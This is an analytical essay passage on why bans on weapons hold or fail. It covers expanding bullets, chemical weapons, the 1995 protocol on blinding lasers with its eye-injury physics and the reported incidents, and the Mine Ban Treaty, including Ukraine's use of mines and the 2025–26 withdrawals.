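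Germany had grounds for one of its charges, because Britain had issued a revolver cartridge with a flat-nosed, unjacketed bullet that soldiers called a "man-stopper". Cornish's *Expanding Bullets*, in 1914-1918-online, says that Britain hastily withdrew it from frontline service after an official German complaint, though other unjacketed revolver bullets were also likely to expand. The article also describes a much less plausible German claim, that Britain had designed its standard rifle bullet so that soldiers could break off the nose.

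Chas, who traces the bullets from the 1870s to the present, names no army that adopted them because an enemy had used them. This is weaker evidence that restraint survived than it seems, because there were so few confirmed defections to respond to. The closest case is the revolver cartridge, which Britain withdrew after a complaint. European armies also did not copy the bullets in the 1890s, when Britain was using them openly, but no ban yet existed and the victims were Afghans and Sudanese.

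### The law today

The 1998 Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a war crime to use expanding bullets in wars between states, in almost the same words as the 1899 declaration. A review conference in 2010 extended the crime to civil wars. Watts notes that the court's definition also requires the user to have known that the bullets would "uselessly aggravate suffering or the wounding effect", which seems to exclude cases where expansion reduces the overall harm. The Red Cross's study of customary law, described in the first section, has no such requirement.

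The United States rejects the Red Cross's rule. Its defence department reviewed the question with the State Department in 2013 and concluded that customary law contains no separate ban on expanding bullets. On this view, they are unlawful only if they are designed to cause superfluous injury, the test for any weapon. The US Army accordingly bought a hollow-point cartridge as well as a jacketed one for the pistol it chose in 2017. The American position was less firm in 1991, when an army legal memorandum cited by Watts indicated that the United States would apply the declaration's terms in wars between states, even though it had never joined.

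The American law of war manual officially endorses the low-utility explanation. It attributes the general lack of use to practical problems, such as safety and the risk of malfunction, and argues that states therefore do not regard the bullets as inherently inhumane. British, Canadian and Australian manuals condemn the bullets outright, but for different reasons. The Canadian manual calls them indiscriminate, which is odd, since a soldier can aim an expanding bullet as well as any other.

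### Why police forces prefer them

Police forces choose expanding bullets even though they add little for armies, because marginal utility depends on who is shooting, at whom, and what other weapons they have. A police officer usually fires a pistol at someone a few metres away, often with bystanders behind, and has no heavier weapon. A bullet that stops an attacker at once, stays in the body and seldom ricochets is an improvement. A soldier's target is usually farther away and may be behind a wall or wearing body armour, so deep penetration is an advantage. Two British doctors, Hamilton and Barker, argued in 1898 that expanding bullets were more merciful because a jacketed one might pass through two or three men and injure a fourth, but to a general this was a reason to prefer the jacketed bullet.

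British soldiers facing a charge in Sudan were in much the same position as the police officer, which is why their army valued the bullets and others did not. Some soldiers today are in that position too. Chas cites American soldiers who complained that their standard rifle round worked poorly at the short ranges of urban fighting, and a military lawyer, Joshua Berry, who defends expanding bullets for stopping suicide bombers. Watts thinks the law probably already allows exceptions for cases like hostage rescue. If low utility were the whole explanation, we would expect armies to adopt these bullets widely for fighting in cities. The British, Canadian and Australian manuals still forbid them in combat, so law or stigma must be part of the explanation.

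The medical case for the rule has not held up well either. Sir Alexander Ogston, a surgeon who defended the British bullet, argued in 1899 that a bullet's weight and speed caused most of the damage. At short range, the British bullet was the slowest in use. By 1914 Germany had a pointed, fully jacketed bullet that was lawful even though it tumbled in the body with dreadful results. The declaration therefore classifies bullets by their construction, which corresponds only roughly to how badly they wound.

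Defining the ban by the bullet's construction may have helped it last, because an inspector can check a bullet's jacket by looking at it, while nobody can settle how much suffering is too much. An army that keeps the rule also gives up very little, since a lawful bullet can wound as badly as a forbidden one. The declaration banned one means of causing an injury and left others open, as the later ban on blinding lasers did.

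The ban is also partly responsible for the evidence of low utility. Armies have had little reason to develop an expanding rifle bullet that feeds reliably and penetrates armour, so nobody knows how good one could be. A century of development might have fixed the faults that the American manual lists. Low utility and the ban have probably reinforced each other, and we cannot tell from the historical record which mattered more.

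### Did armies give up gas because it adds little?

The historian Bret Devereaux applies the low-utility explanation to gas in ACOUP's *Collections* (2020). In his view, the most capable armies gave up both gas and bombing from airships because neither works well enough within the way they fight.

He first argues that a modern gas mask and suit, which together cost less than a soldier's rifle, make an enemy's large and expensive gas stockpile nearly useless, whereas no armour a person can carry will stop a one-ton bomb. Gas also works in the open only in enormous quantities. In 1995 a Japanese cult released about five litres of sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway, where conditions were close to ideal for an attacker, and killed about a dozen people. An army would need many tons, and most nerve agents are expensive and do not keep for long.

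The most original part of Devereaux's argument is that gas can hinder an army that relies on movement. Devereaux borrows the idea of a "modern system" of fighting from the political scientist Stephen Biddle. Armies that have mastered it survive by hiding and spreading out, and win by moving faster than the enemy can react. Mustard gas lingers on the ground, so an army that uses it contaminates the land it wants to cross. Gas is more useful to armies that fight from fixed positions, and Devereaux points out that its main users since the First World War, Iraq and Syria, had weak armies of this kind.

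Much of the evidence from the Second World War fits the low-utility explanation. Germany had little use for gas in its fast advances of 1939 and 1940, and the planners who talked Churchill out of using it in 1944 gave largely practical reasons. Devereaux finds it hard to believe that Stalin, with the Germans close to Moscow, would have held back a weapon he thought could win the war.

But a weapon can have high marginal utility without winning a war. Even armies that prefer to move sometimes have to attack or defend a fixed place, and planners expected gas to help most there. Britain meant to use it against a German landing in 1940, the Allies feared it on the Normandy beaches, and some American officers wanted it for the caves and tunnels of the Pacific. Devereaux himself says that nearly every power stockpiled mustard gas, typically in tens of thousands of tons, and that everyone seems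 to have expected gas to be used. Cheap protection was also far from universal. Germany, for example, had a shortage of masks.

These planners may have been wrong, since some of them worked for chemical services that wanted a bigger role, and gas had disappointed the generals of the First World War. But a government decides based on what it believes a weapon will do. If its advisers expected a large gain and it still refused, low utility cannot explain the refusal.

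Watts offers a better version of the low-utility argument because he compares gas with the weapon most like it. Like gas, burning fuel can get into a bunker, but it acts faster, leaves less behind and is less likely to drift back over the attacker's own troops. The Americans had flamethrowers on Iwo Jima, so the marginal utility of gas was only what it would have added to them. That could still have been a great deal, because a man with a flamethrower had to get close to the cave, while gas could have reached the defenders before any American landed.

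## A narrow ban with permitted substitutes: blinding lasers

On Iwo Jima, flamethrowers happened to give American troops a lawful way to do part of what gas would have done. The governments that banned blinding lasers in 1995 deliberately left such alternatives open. Their protocol forbids one kind of laser weapon, but armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, disable cameras and dazzle people for a few minutes. Substitutes, meaning permitted weapons that do much the same job as the banned one, make a ban easier to keep, but they can also make a breach harder to recognise.

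### How a laser injures the eye

The eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The light there can be 100,000 times as intense as at the eye's surface. *Macular Burns from Nonmedical Lasers* gives the dangerous wavelengths as 380 to 1,400 nanometres, which covers visible light and the near infrared. People usually blink or flinch within a quarter of a second of a bright flash, but they cannot see the near infrared, so they do not react to it.

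Intense light kills retinal cells by heating them. Weaker light can also kill them over a longer exposure by setting off harmful chemical reactions, according to *Damage processes in extended laser exposures using an in vitro model*. The location of the injury largely determines how disabling it is. *Photic Maculopathy Caused by a Laser Pointer* notes that people lose more sight when the burn reaches the fovea, the small central area used for reading and recognising faces.

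A dazzler is a laser that floods the eye with visible light, usually green, so that a person cannot aim, steer or see past the glare. Vision returns within seconds or minutes if the dose is low enough. The dose depends on the laser's power, the distance and the length of exposure. For a beam of power *P* that spreads at an angle *θ*, the average intensity at distance *r* is roughly

*E = 4P / π(θr)²*

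Safety engineers put the limit for a quarter-second exposure to visible light at 2.5 milliwatts per square centimetre. A dazzler with a power of 250 milliwatts and a beam that widens by one metre per kilometre would deliver about 0.13 milliwatts per square centimetre at 500 metres, a twentieth of the limit. At 20 metres it would deliver about 80, more than thirty times the limit. The beam becomes safe for the naked eye at roughly 110 metres, but binoculars that magnify seven times can concentrate the light almost fiftyfold, which would put a soldier at 500 metres over the limit too. The limit includes a safety margin, so exceeding it does not always cause an injury.

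The same device can therefore dazzle one person and permanently injure another. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, says that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. A pilot who sees a green flash cannot tell how powerful the laser was or what its designers meant it to do.

### What the protocol forbids

Protocol IV of the CCW defines the banned weapon by its purpose. It covers lasers specifically designed to blind permanently "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". That phrase settled an argument over whether "specifically" meant "exclusively". The French took it that way, while the American delegates said it also covered weapons that had blinding as only one of their functions. The Red Cross persuaded the negotiators to write the American meaning into the text.

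| Conduct | Position under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Using a laser designed to blind people permanently | Forbidden |
| Transferring such a laser to a state or armed group | Forbidden |
| Developing, making or storing one | Not forbidden |
| Dazzling someone temporarily | Allowed, with precautions against permanent blindness |
| Blinding someone by accident with a range-finder | Allowed, if the army took feasible precautions |
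| Disabling a camera or other sensor | Allowed, with the same precautions |
| Aiming a laser at a soldier's binoculars | Unclear |

The last row matters because a laser does nothing to a pair of binoculars but may blind the person looking through them. The protocol permits "incidental or collateral" blindness from lasers used against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this exception cannot cover binoculars, since the injury would be direct and deliberate.

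Britain and the United States worried that soldiers who used laser range-finders might face war crimes charges if somebody lost their sight. The negotiators therefore placed the duty to take precautions on states, which must train their forces to avoid blinding people. German delegates objected that the conference should worry about the victims of blinding rather than possible war criminals.

The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision, equivalent to eyesight worse than 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what someone with normal vision sees at 200. John Marshall, an eye specialist whom the Red Cross brought to Vienna, told delegates that this scale measures blur, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Some delegations still insisted on a number, and one said its weapons designers needed it.

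The protocol has no verification system. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. Austria proposed that parties should at least consult each other about suspected violations. India strongly supported the proposal, but it also lapsed, largely for lack of time.

The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998, according to the UN treaty record on the legal database vLex, and had 111 parties in March 2025, according to UNODA. Under the CCW, parties remain bound towards each other in a war that involves an outsider, unlike the parties to the 1899 declarations. But the protocol does not bind them towards an enemy that has neither joined nor agreed to apply it.

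### Agreement before the weapons spread

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed that the International Conference of the Red Cross declare it illegal to use lasers against people. Most governments did not know that anyone was developing such weapons and thought they were science fiction. The few governments interested in the weapons opposed the proposal, and it failed.

The Red Cross then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At one of them, the experts compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that being blinded was better than being killed. The objection is reasonable, since the law lets a soldier shoot an enemy in the head but not deliberately blind him. The Red Cross replied that sudden blindness causes severe depression and lasting disability, and that soldiers had no effective protection against the lasers. It also expected weapons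 this small to spread widely.

People who want to ban a weapon before anyone has used it have no victims to show the public, so they often invoke the horror of an older weapon. In 1994 the Red Cross published the brochure *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas. Doctors, veterans and organisations of blind people joined the campaign.

The United States still opposed a ban in January 1995. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, told a preparatory meeting that the difficulties a ban would cause for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Two products then made the danger harder to dismiss.

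The first was the Chinese ZM-87, which the state arms company Norinco offered as a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia in the spring of 1995. Norinco's sales leaflet advertised it as a way to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, especially those aiming through optical instruments. The second was the American Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to find and jam enemy optics, but it could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away, and the army had not ruled out using it for this.

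In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, some of them dormant. The Pentagon began a high-level review, and 51 members of Congress wrote in support of a ban. On 1 September the defence secretary, William Perry, prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and backed negotiations, while insisting that other lasers were vital to American forces. His department ordered the army to stop the rifle-mounted system on 5 October, eight days before the conference in Vienna adopted the protocol.

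The United States gave up little with the change, because its forces kept the lasers they used every day. A Pentagon spokesman also said the United States hoped to stop the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon". Cheap portable lasers would have threatened American pilots and gunners as much as anyone, so the United States had a selfish reason to want other countries to give them up.

China had expressed no view before the conference but was willing to negotiate. It opposed a German draft as too weak because the draft covered orders to blind people but not soldiers who did so on their own initiative. Doswald-Beck reported signs in 1996 that Norinco had withdrawn its weapon from sale.

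It is uncertain how far China gave up the technology. TheBlaze (2018) quotes a 2015 report in a Chinese military newspaper that the country had been updating its "home-made blinding laser weapons". The phrase may refer to dazzlers. Even if it refers to weapons designed to blind, the protocol does not prohibit making or keeping them.

### Has anyone broken the ban?

Ships were shining lasers at aircraft well before 1995. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Ship Aimed Laser-Like Beam at Plane, Pentagon Says* describes a 1987 incident in which a Soviet ship allegedly blinded an American co-pilot temporarily. The best-known incidents since 1995 are similar, and none took place during a war between the countries involved. This matters legally because the CCW applies to armed conflict. Austria proposed that the protocol also apply in peacetime, but the negotiators did not adopt the proposal.

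On 4 April 1997, Jack Daly, an American naval officer, was in a Canadian helicopter photographing the Russian merchant ship Kapitan Man in the Strait of Juan de Fuca, near the coast of Washington state. He developed eye pain, and military specialists found small retinal burns that they thought a laser had very probably caused. American officials detained the ship and searched it for two hours without finding a laser. The Pentagon said in a statement, reproduced in *DOD confirms eye injury to copter passenger*, that the injury was consistent with a low-level laser such as a range-finder but that no evidence linked the injury to the ship.

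Daly (1999) testified that both he and the Canadian pilot had suffered permanent damage. In 2003 the Pentagon's inspector general recommended that the navy treat Daly's injuries as the result of a hostile act and consider him for a medal (The Washington Times, 2003). But in a medical review the following year, Martin Mainster and two colleagues attributed his symptoms to an existing autoimmune illness and noted that 17 other eye doctors had found no evidence of a laser injury. The incident could not have violated the protocol, which was not yet in force, and there may have been no laser.

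In 2018, the United States accused China of shining lasers from its base in Djibouti at American aircraft using a nearby airfield. Army Times (2018) reported that two airmen aboard a C-130 transport plane suffered minor injuries from what the Pentagon called a "military grade" laser, and that the Pentagon expected no long-term effects. Washington lodged a formal protest and asked China to investigate. China denied the accusation. If the American account is right, the laser dazzled the airmen dangerously, but the incident is not evidence of a weapon designed to blind permanently.

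The Philippine coast guard said that a Chinese coast guard ship pointed a laser at its vessel BRP Malapascua in the South China Sea on 6 February 2023 and temporarily blinded members of the crew, according to Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023). The Philippines published photographs and summoned the Chinese ambassador. China said its crew had used a hand-held laser speed detector and a green pointer to measure distance and signal direction. On either account, the known facts suggest temporary dazzling rather than the use of a banned weapon.

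Germany said in July 2025 that a Chinese warship had aimed a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea, where the aircraft was taking part in an EU mission to protect shipping. The crew broke off the flight and landed in Djibouti. Germany summoned the Chinese ambassador, and China denied the German account. The type of laser is unclear, because an aircraft crew could mistake a range-finder for a dazzler. No one was hurt, so there is no evidence that the ship breached the ban.

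In November 2026 a Facebook user falsely claimed that a Chinese naval ship had blinded a Filipino soldier aboard the BRP Sierra Madre, a grounded ship that serves as a Philippine outpost. VERA Files' *NO report of Chinese ship hitting BRP Sierra Madre personnel with laser* (2026) found no report of any such attack, and the posts carried AI-content labels. A government that hears of such an attack has no inspectors to call on, so it has to rely on doctors and its own investigators. Doctors can disagree for a long time, as they did in Daly's case.

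The accusing governments protested these incidents and, as far as is publicly known, did not respond with lasers of their own. But none of the incidents has been confirmed as a violation, so their restraint is weak evidence that they would keep the ban after a confirmed breach.

### Is this the most successful pre-emptive ban?

Scharre and Lamberth say that the ban has worked "remarkably well to date", and they count it among the agreements that give states a clear line to follow. The line is fairly clear to a government deciding what to build, but it is much harder for a pilot whose eyes hurt to tell whether someone has crossed it. Mustard gas in a shell fragment is good evidence of a forbidden weapon, whereas a retinal burn may come from a forbidden weapon, a carelessly used range-finder or something other than a laser.

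The best evidence that the ban restrained anyone is the Pentagon's cancellation of the rifle system. The army could have argued that the protocol allowed the system because its official purpose was to attack optics. Doswald-Beck took the cancellation as a sign that states were following the protocol's general aim and not merely its wording. The stigma attached to blinding probably helped. Supporters of a ban had pointed out that many countries still executed criminals but none still blinded them as punishment.

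The permitted substitutes made it easier to give up blinding weapons. An army can still dazzle a driver to stop a car at a checkpoint, or attack a tank's sensor to disable its sights. These alternatives lower the gain from using a blinding weapon, *G* in the first section's inequality. Some gain remains, because a soldier stopped by a dazzler can fight again a few minutes later.

The main objection to this case is that nobody wanted to break the ban, so it has not been tested. That was not quite true in 1995, since the US Army had hoped to buy one blinding laser and a Chinese company was trying to sell another. But these weapons were not important to how either country fought, so neither had to give up much. They may also have become less useful since, because more soldiers now watch the battlefield on screens, where a laser can damage the camera but not the eye.

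Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle. This overlooks the equally early ban on gas shells in 1899. Neil Renic, a researcher on the ethics of war who presented a project on the timing of weapons rules at the University of Oxford, distinguishes rules made before a weapon's first use in battle, rules made while it is new, and rules made after armies have used it widely. The earliest rules have a mixed record:

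- **Explosive bullets, 1868.** Russia proposed the ban after developing bullets that exploded even in soft targets such as the human body. States have mostly kept it.
- **Bombs from balloons, 1899.** Governments accepted a ban for only five years because they expected more accurate airships. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in the air and opposed a general renewal. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya in 1911.
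- **Gas shells, 1899.** The ban failed in the First World War.
- **Blinding lasers, 1995.** Nobody has confirmed a use in battle that violated the ban.

Timing alone doesn't explain the difference between these cases. Acting early helps because armies have little invested in the weapon, as with gas in 1899. But at that stage nobody knows how useful the weapon will become, and the bans on aerial bombing and gas both failed once armies saw a use for those weapons. Fear of a useful weapon can also create support for a ban. Britain refused to ratify the balloon ban in 1899 but wanted to extend it in 1907, when it worried that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy.

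An early rule may still be worth having if it fails, because later lawmakers can build on it. Jurists drafted rules for air warfare in 1923 that governments never adopted, and the rules did not protect the people of Hamburg or Tokyo from bombing in the Second World War. Yet the League of Nations used them to condemn the bombing of cities in Spain and China in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court relied on them in 1963 when it judged the atomic bombings. The chance of helping later lawmakers is a good reason to attempt an early ban, but it is a poor measure of the ban's success, because almost no outcome would then count as failure.

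The laser ban and the older ban on explosive bullets have both done well by the stricter standard of whether states stopped using or buying the weapons. Neither record shows how a state would respond to a serious breach. The substitutes that now make restraint easy would also help a state retaliate if an enemy began blinding its soldiers in large numbers. An army with lasers for dazzling people and attacking optics already has the suppliers, the trained operators and perhaps a device that can blind at close range, so *C*, the cost of changing equipment and doctrine, would be low. The protocol would not stop it from building more powerful lasers in advance.

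## A ban that does not depend on the enemy: anti-personnel mines

The laser protocol allows a government to build and store the weapon it has promised not to use. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids possession as well as use, and goes further than any of the older agreements in binding each state regardless of what its enemies do. Between December 2025 and February 2026, five members that border Russia left the treaty. By then Ukraine, which could not lawfully leave, was using anti-personnel mines in the war.

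### What the treaty requires

The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. This excludes anti-tank mines, even those with a device that sets them off when somebody tries to lift them, and mines that a soldier fires by hand on seeing the enemy. Armies that joined the ban therefore kept some close substitutes.

Members may keep only a few anti-personnel mines, for training deminers. They must destroy the rest within four years and clear their mined land within ten, according to Global Rift. The treaty also forbids reservations, so no government could add the condition that many had attached to the Geneva Protocol, which released them from the ban if the enemy broke it first.

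A member may withdraw by giving six months' notice, with its reasons, to the other parties and the UN Security Council. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over, regardless of who started the war or whether the enemy uses mines. This clause keeps a state in the treaty when it is most tempted to leave, but it also gives a government that fears a war, and might want to use mines in it, a reason to leave while still at peace.

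### How the campaign made mines shameful

In the 1980s most officers regarded anti-personnel mines as ordinary equipment. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992 to change this. The founders included Human Rights Watch and the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a British charity that clears mines, so neither is a neutral observer of the ban.

Unlike campaigners against blinding lasers, who had to ask people to imagine the victims, the ICBL could introduce people to real ones. Red Cross surgeons described the children they had operated on, survivors spoke at conferences, and in January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked along a cleared lane through an Angolan minefield in front of television cameras. Diplomats had been discussing how to use mines responsibly, with maps, fences and timers. The campaign changed the debate by arguing that a mine cannot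 distinguish a soldier from a child and keeps working after the peace is signed. Governments that wanted to keep mines then had to show that they were worth the amputations they caused.

The governments that wanted a ban also had to bypass those that did not. CCW talks required consensus and had produced only modest limits. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, closed a conference of 50 states and 24 observers by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. The ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize before the signing. Global Rift reports that the treaty took effect on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. It moved that quickly partly because the process left out the states most likely to object, including Russia.

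Landmine Monitor, the ICBL's annual research report, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. But most of those governments had promised to do so by treaty, so the conduct of states outside the treaty is better evidence of a stigma against mines. The United States never joined, because it wanted mines to defend South Korea. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the US nevertheless stopped producing them and used them only once between the treaty's signing and 2024, in Afghanistan in 2002.

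### What mines add to a defence

Mines are mainly used to delay attackers. Suppose infantry have to cross 300 metres of open ground. At five kilometres an hour, they need less than four minutes. If mines force them to probe the soil and clear a lane, and the crossing takes an hour, the defenders have more than fifteen times as long to shoot at them. These figures are invented, but the extra time is why armies say that a minefield is only as good as the guns covering it. If nobody is there to shoot, the attackers lose only an hour and perhaps a few men. Armies also use anti-personnel mines to steer attackers towards the guns, and to stop enemy engineers from walking up to anti-tank mines and removing them.

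In 1996 the Red Cross published a study of how armies had used anti-personnel mines in 26 conflicts since 1940. Patrick Blagden, the retired British brigadier who wrote it, found that even massive use usually had little or no effect on the outcome. That same year, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, publicly told President Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible.

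Blagden's test is strict, since few weapons decide a war by themselves. A small country may only want to delay an invasion for a week until its allies arrive, and a weapon can be worth having for that even if it isn't decisive. The same objection applies to the argument that armies gave up gas because it could not win wars.

The fighting in Ukraine has strengthened the case for mines. In the summer of 2023 Ukrainian brigades attacking in the south ran into Russian minefields that were hundreds of metres deep in places, and the offensive stalled. But the Russians had laid anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. Anti-tank mines, which the treaty permits, stopped the vehicles, and anti-personnel mines slowed the men sent to clear a path on foot. Nobody has worked out how much of the delay the banned mines caused, which a government would need to know to judge how much they add to the permitted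 ones.

### Colombia, Thailand and the United States

Colombia is probably the clearest case of a treaty member that kept the ban while its enemy used mines. The FARC, the country's largest guerrilla army, made mines cheaply from items such as plastic bottles and syringes, and laid them around camps and coca fields and on paths where soldiers would pursue them. Colombian records list more than 12,000 mine victims since 1990, most of them soldiers and police. The army knew how to use mines, having laid them around more than thirty of its bases. Colombia joined the treaty in 2000, destroyed its stocks within four years, and cleared the minefields around the bases by about 2010, while the war continued. No evidence has emerged that the army went back to using mines as a policy.

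Fear of retaliation cannot explain why Colombia kept the ban, because the FARC was already laying as many mines as it could. Military needs probably explain a good deal, since the army was chasing a smaller enemy through mountains and forest, and its own mines would have got in its way. The government also gained from being able to present mines as the guerrillas' crime. In 2015 the two sides began clearing mines together as part of their peace talks, with help from Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation. Other armed groups in Colombia kept using mines. *Major Findings* (2025), published by the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, lists Colombia among ten member states where armed groups used them.

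Thailand and Cambodia both belong to the treaty, so a breach by either would be one member defecting against another. Mines injured Thai soldiers patrolling the disputed border on 16 and 23 July 2025, and on 24 July the two armies began five days of fighting. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying the mines recently. Cambodia denied it and blamed mines left from its civil war, which ended in the 1990s. According to UN News (2025), Thailand has presented evidence that the mines were new. Landmine Monitor's next report found evidence of new use on the border but did not confirm who was responsible, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The Star's *Cambodia reiterates support for mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Cambodian official told a meeting of the parties that his country "remains fully committed" to the treaty's norms.

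The Thai case is therefore weaker than it first looks. It is not certain that Cambodia broke the ban, and the main evidence for Thailand's restraint is that nobody has shown it laid mines. Thailand destroyed its stockpile in 2003 and would have needed time to replace it. It also had better ways to hit back, such as the F-16s that bombed Cambodian positions on the first day of the fighting. Thailand apparently did not retaliate with mines, and it used the treaty's procedure to demand an explanation from Cambodia.

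The United States in Afghanistan fits the definition of surviving restraint at least as well, although the treaty did not bind it. For years the Taliban killed and maimed American soldiers with home-made bombs that went off when somebody stepped on a pressure plate, and the treaty would class these as anti-personnel mines. The United States had about three million mines in storage and, apart from the incident in 2002, left them there. Mines are most useful to an army that has to hold ground with too few soldiers, so they offered little to American troops, who, like Colombian ones, were usually the stronger side and wanted to move around.

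### Ukraine under the ban

Ukraine is fighting that kind of war. It joined the mine ban treaty in 2006 with millions of mines inherited from the Soviet Union, and it missed the treaty's June 2010 deadline for destroying them. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that it still had some 4.3 million in late 2024. Like the United States in Afghanistan, Ukraine had a large stock of mines while an enemy was using mines against its soldiers, but unlike the United States it was bound by the treaty.

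Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively since the war in eastern Ukraine began in 2014. Ukrainian forces are not known to have used them on any scale between then and 2022. If that record is right, Ukraine showed restraint for almost eight years while its enemy used a weapon that Ukraine also had in its depots. The front hardly moved for most of that time, and the survival of the state was not in question.

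Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 changed both conditions. Liang notes that Human Rights Watch accused Ukraine of scattering mines by rocket that year. In November 2024, Ukraine told the treaty's members that it still intended to destroy its Soviet mines, but in the same month it accepted new mines from the United States.

President Biden's administration announced transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024, as a "limited exception" to its own policy against supplying them. American officials said that Russian infantry were now leading attacks on foot, ahead of their vehicles, and that Ukraine needed something to slow them down. Anti-tank mines cannot do this, so this was a rare case in which someone had identified a task for which the permitted substitutes were not enough. The mines were "non-persistent", meaning they destroy themselves or go dead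 after a set time, but the treaty bans this type too.

In June 2025 President Zelensky signed a decree to leave the treaty. The withdrawal clause would have kept Ukraine bound until the end of the war, so in July the government told the UN that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension. The general law of treaties lets a state suspend some agreements when another party commits a serious breach, but Russia is not a party, and the rule does not apply to humanitarian provisions that protect people. A state may also argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. That is hard to argue about a war, because the treaty covers weapons of war and applies "under any circumstances".

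The other members rejected the suspension at their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* lists Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia among the states that had lodged formal objections. Colombia had itself kept the ban through a long war. The organisation's international director, Rune Dale-Andresen, said that accepting the suspension would have opened "a back door" for states to set aside their duties in wartime, when civilians most need them.

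Landmine Monitor's 2025 edition reported increasing signs of Ukrainian mine use but could not determine its extent. The 2026 edition states that Ukraine has been using mines, according to ABC News. The most detailed public account of what that edition says about production is Балакирев (2026), *Киев нарушает Оттавскую конвенцию, наладив выпуск мин на 3D-принтерах*, a summary by Russian state media, which have a strong interest in stressing Ukrainian violations. According to this summary, Ukrainian companies and private individuals have made mines since 2024 despite official denials, and a group called DrukArmy has used 3D printers to mass-produce a type known as Wing since the summer of 2025. The summary also says that Ukrainian troops delivered mines by artillery and drone between 2024 and 2026.

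If these findings are right, Ukraine has broken a ban that still binds it. The words "never under any circumstances" did not prevent this, but they did affect how governments responded. If the mine ban had worked like the Geneva Protocol with its usual reservation, Russia's first use would have released Ukraine and left other governments no legal ground for complaint. Instead, friendly governments have told Ukraine in writing that it has no such release. Ukraine still denies part of what it is accused of, so using mines still carries some stigma.

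The mines will also outlast the war. About 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, almost a quarter of the country, may be contaminated with mines or unexploded ammunition, mostly because of Russia's invasion. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine demines over 1,300 hectares in September* that the Ukrainian military cleared 1,347 hectares that month. At that rate, clearing the whole area would take about 800 years, although surveys normally show that most suspect land is safe. The Ukrainian defence ministry has counted 510 people killed and 1,247 injured by mines and other explosive objects between the start of the full-scale invasion and 31 October 2026, according to NV's *510 people killed by mines and explosive objects in Ukraine* (2026).

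Landmine Monitor recorded at least 6,929 casualties worldwide in 2025, a tenth more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives at least 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured, which leaves a few dozen whose fate nobody recorded. About 84 per cent of the casualties were civilians. The figures also include casualties from home-made mines and leftover shells and bombs, and Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602) had the most. They show the harm such weapons do to civilians but do not measure the effect of the breaches in Ukraine.

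### American policy since December 2025

The Biden administration's transfers were an exception to a 2022 policy that otherwise reserved American mines for the defence of South Korea. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded that policy in a memo that The Washington Post made public later that month. Abramson reports that the memo allows the United States to use mines anywhere in the world and lets its regional commanders decide when and where to lay non-persistent ones. It is unclear whether President Trump has continued the deliveries to Ukraine.

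The United States has changed its policy on anti-personnel mines with almost every change of president since the 1990s. It refrained from using them for many years but was never legally required to, so a memo was enough to end that policy.

### Five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April, and all five governments gave formal notice of withdrawal between 27 June and 20 August. None was at war, so the usual six-month notice period applied.

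| State | Joined the treaty | Withdrawal took effect | Plans to produce mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | December 2025 | None among the plans Abramson lists |
| Latvia | 2005 | December 2025 | None among the plans Abramson lists |
| Lithuania | 2003 | December 2025 | Yes |
| Finland | 2012 | January 2026 | Yes |
| Poland | 2012 | February 2026 | Yes |

Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to make millions of anti-personnel mines. Each country had destroyed about a million after joining the ban.

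The five have not defected, and none is known to have laid a mine since leaving. They also remain bound by the older CCW rules on mines, which require armies to record and mark minefields and to fit mines scattered from a distance with a self-destruct mechanism. But they are removing the most reliable obstacle to future use, the time a state without mines or factories needs to acquire them. Finland and Poland will no longer face that delay once they have their millions of mines.

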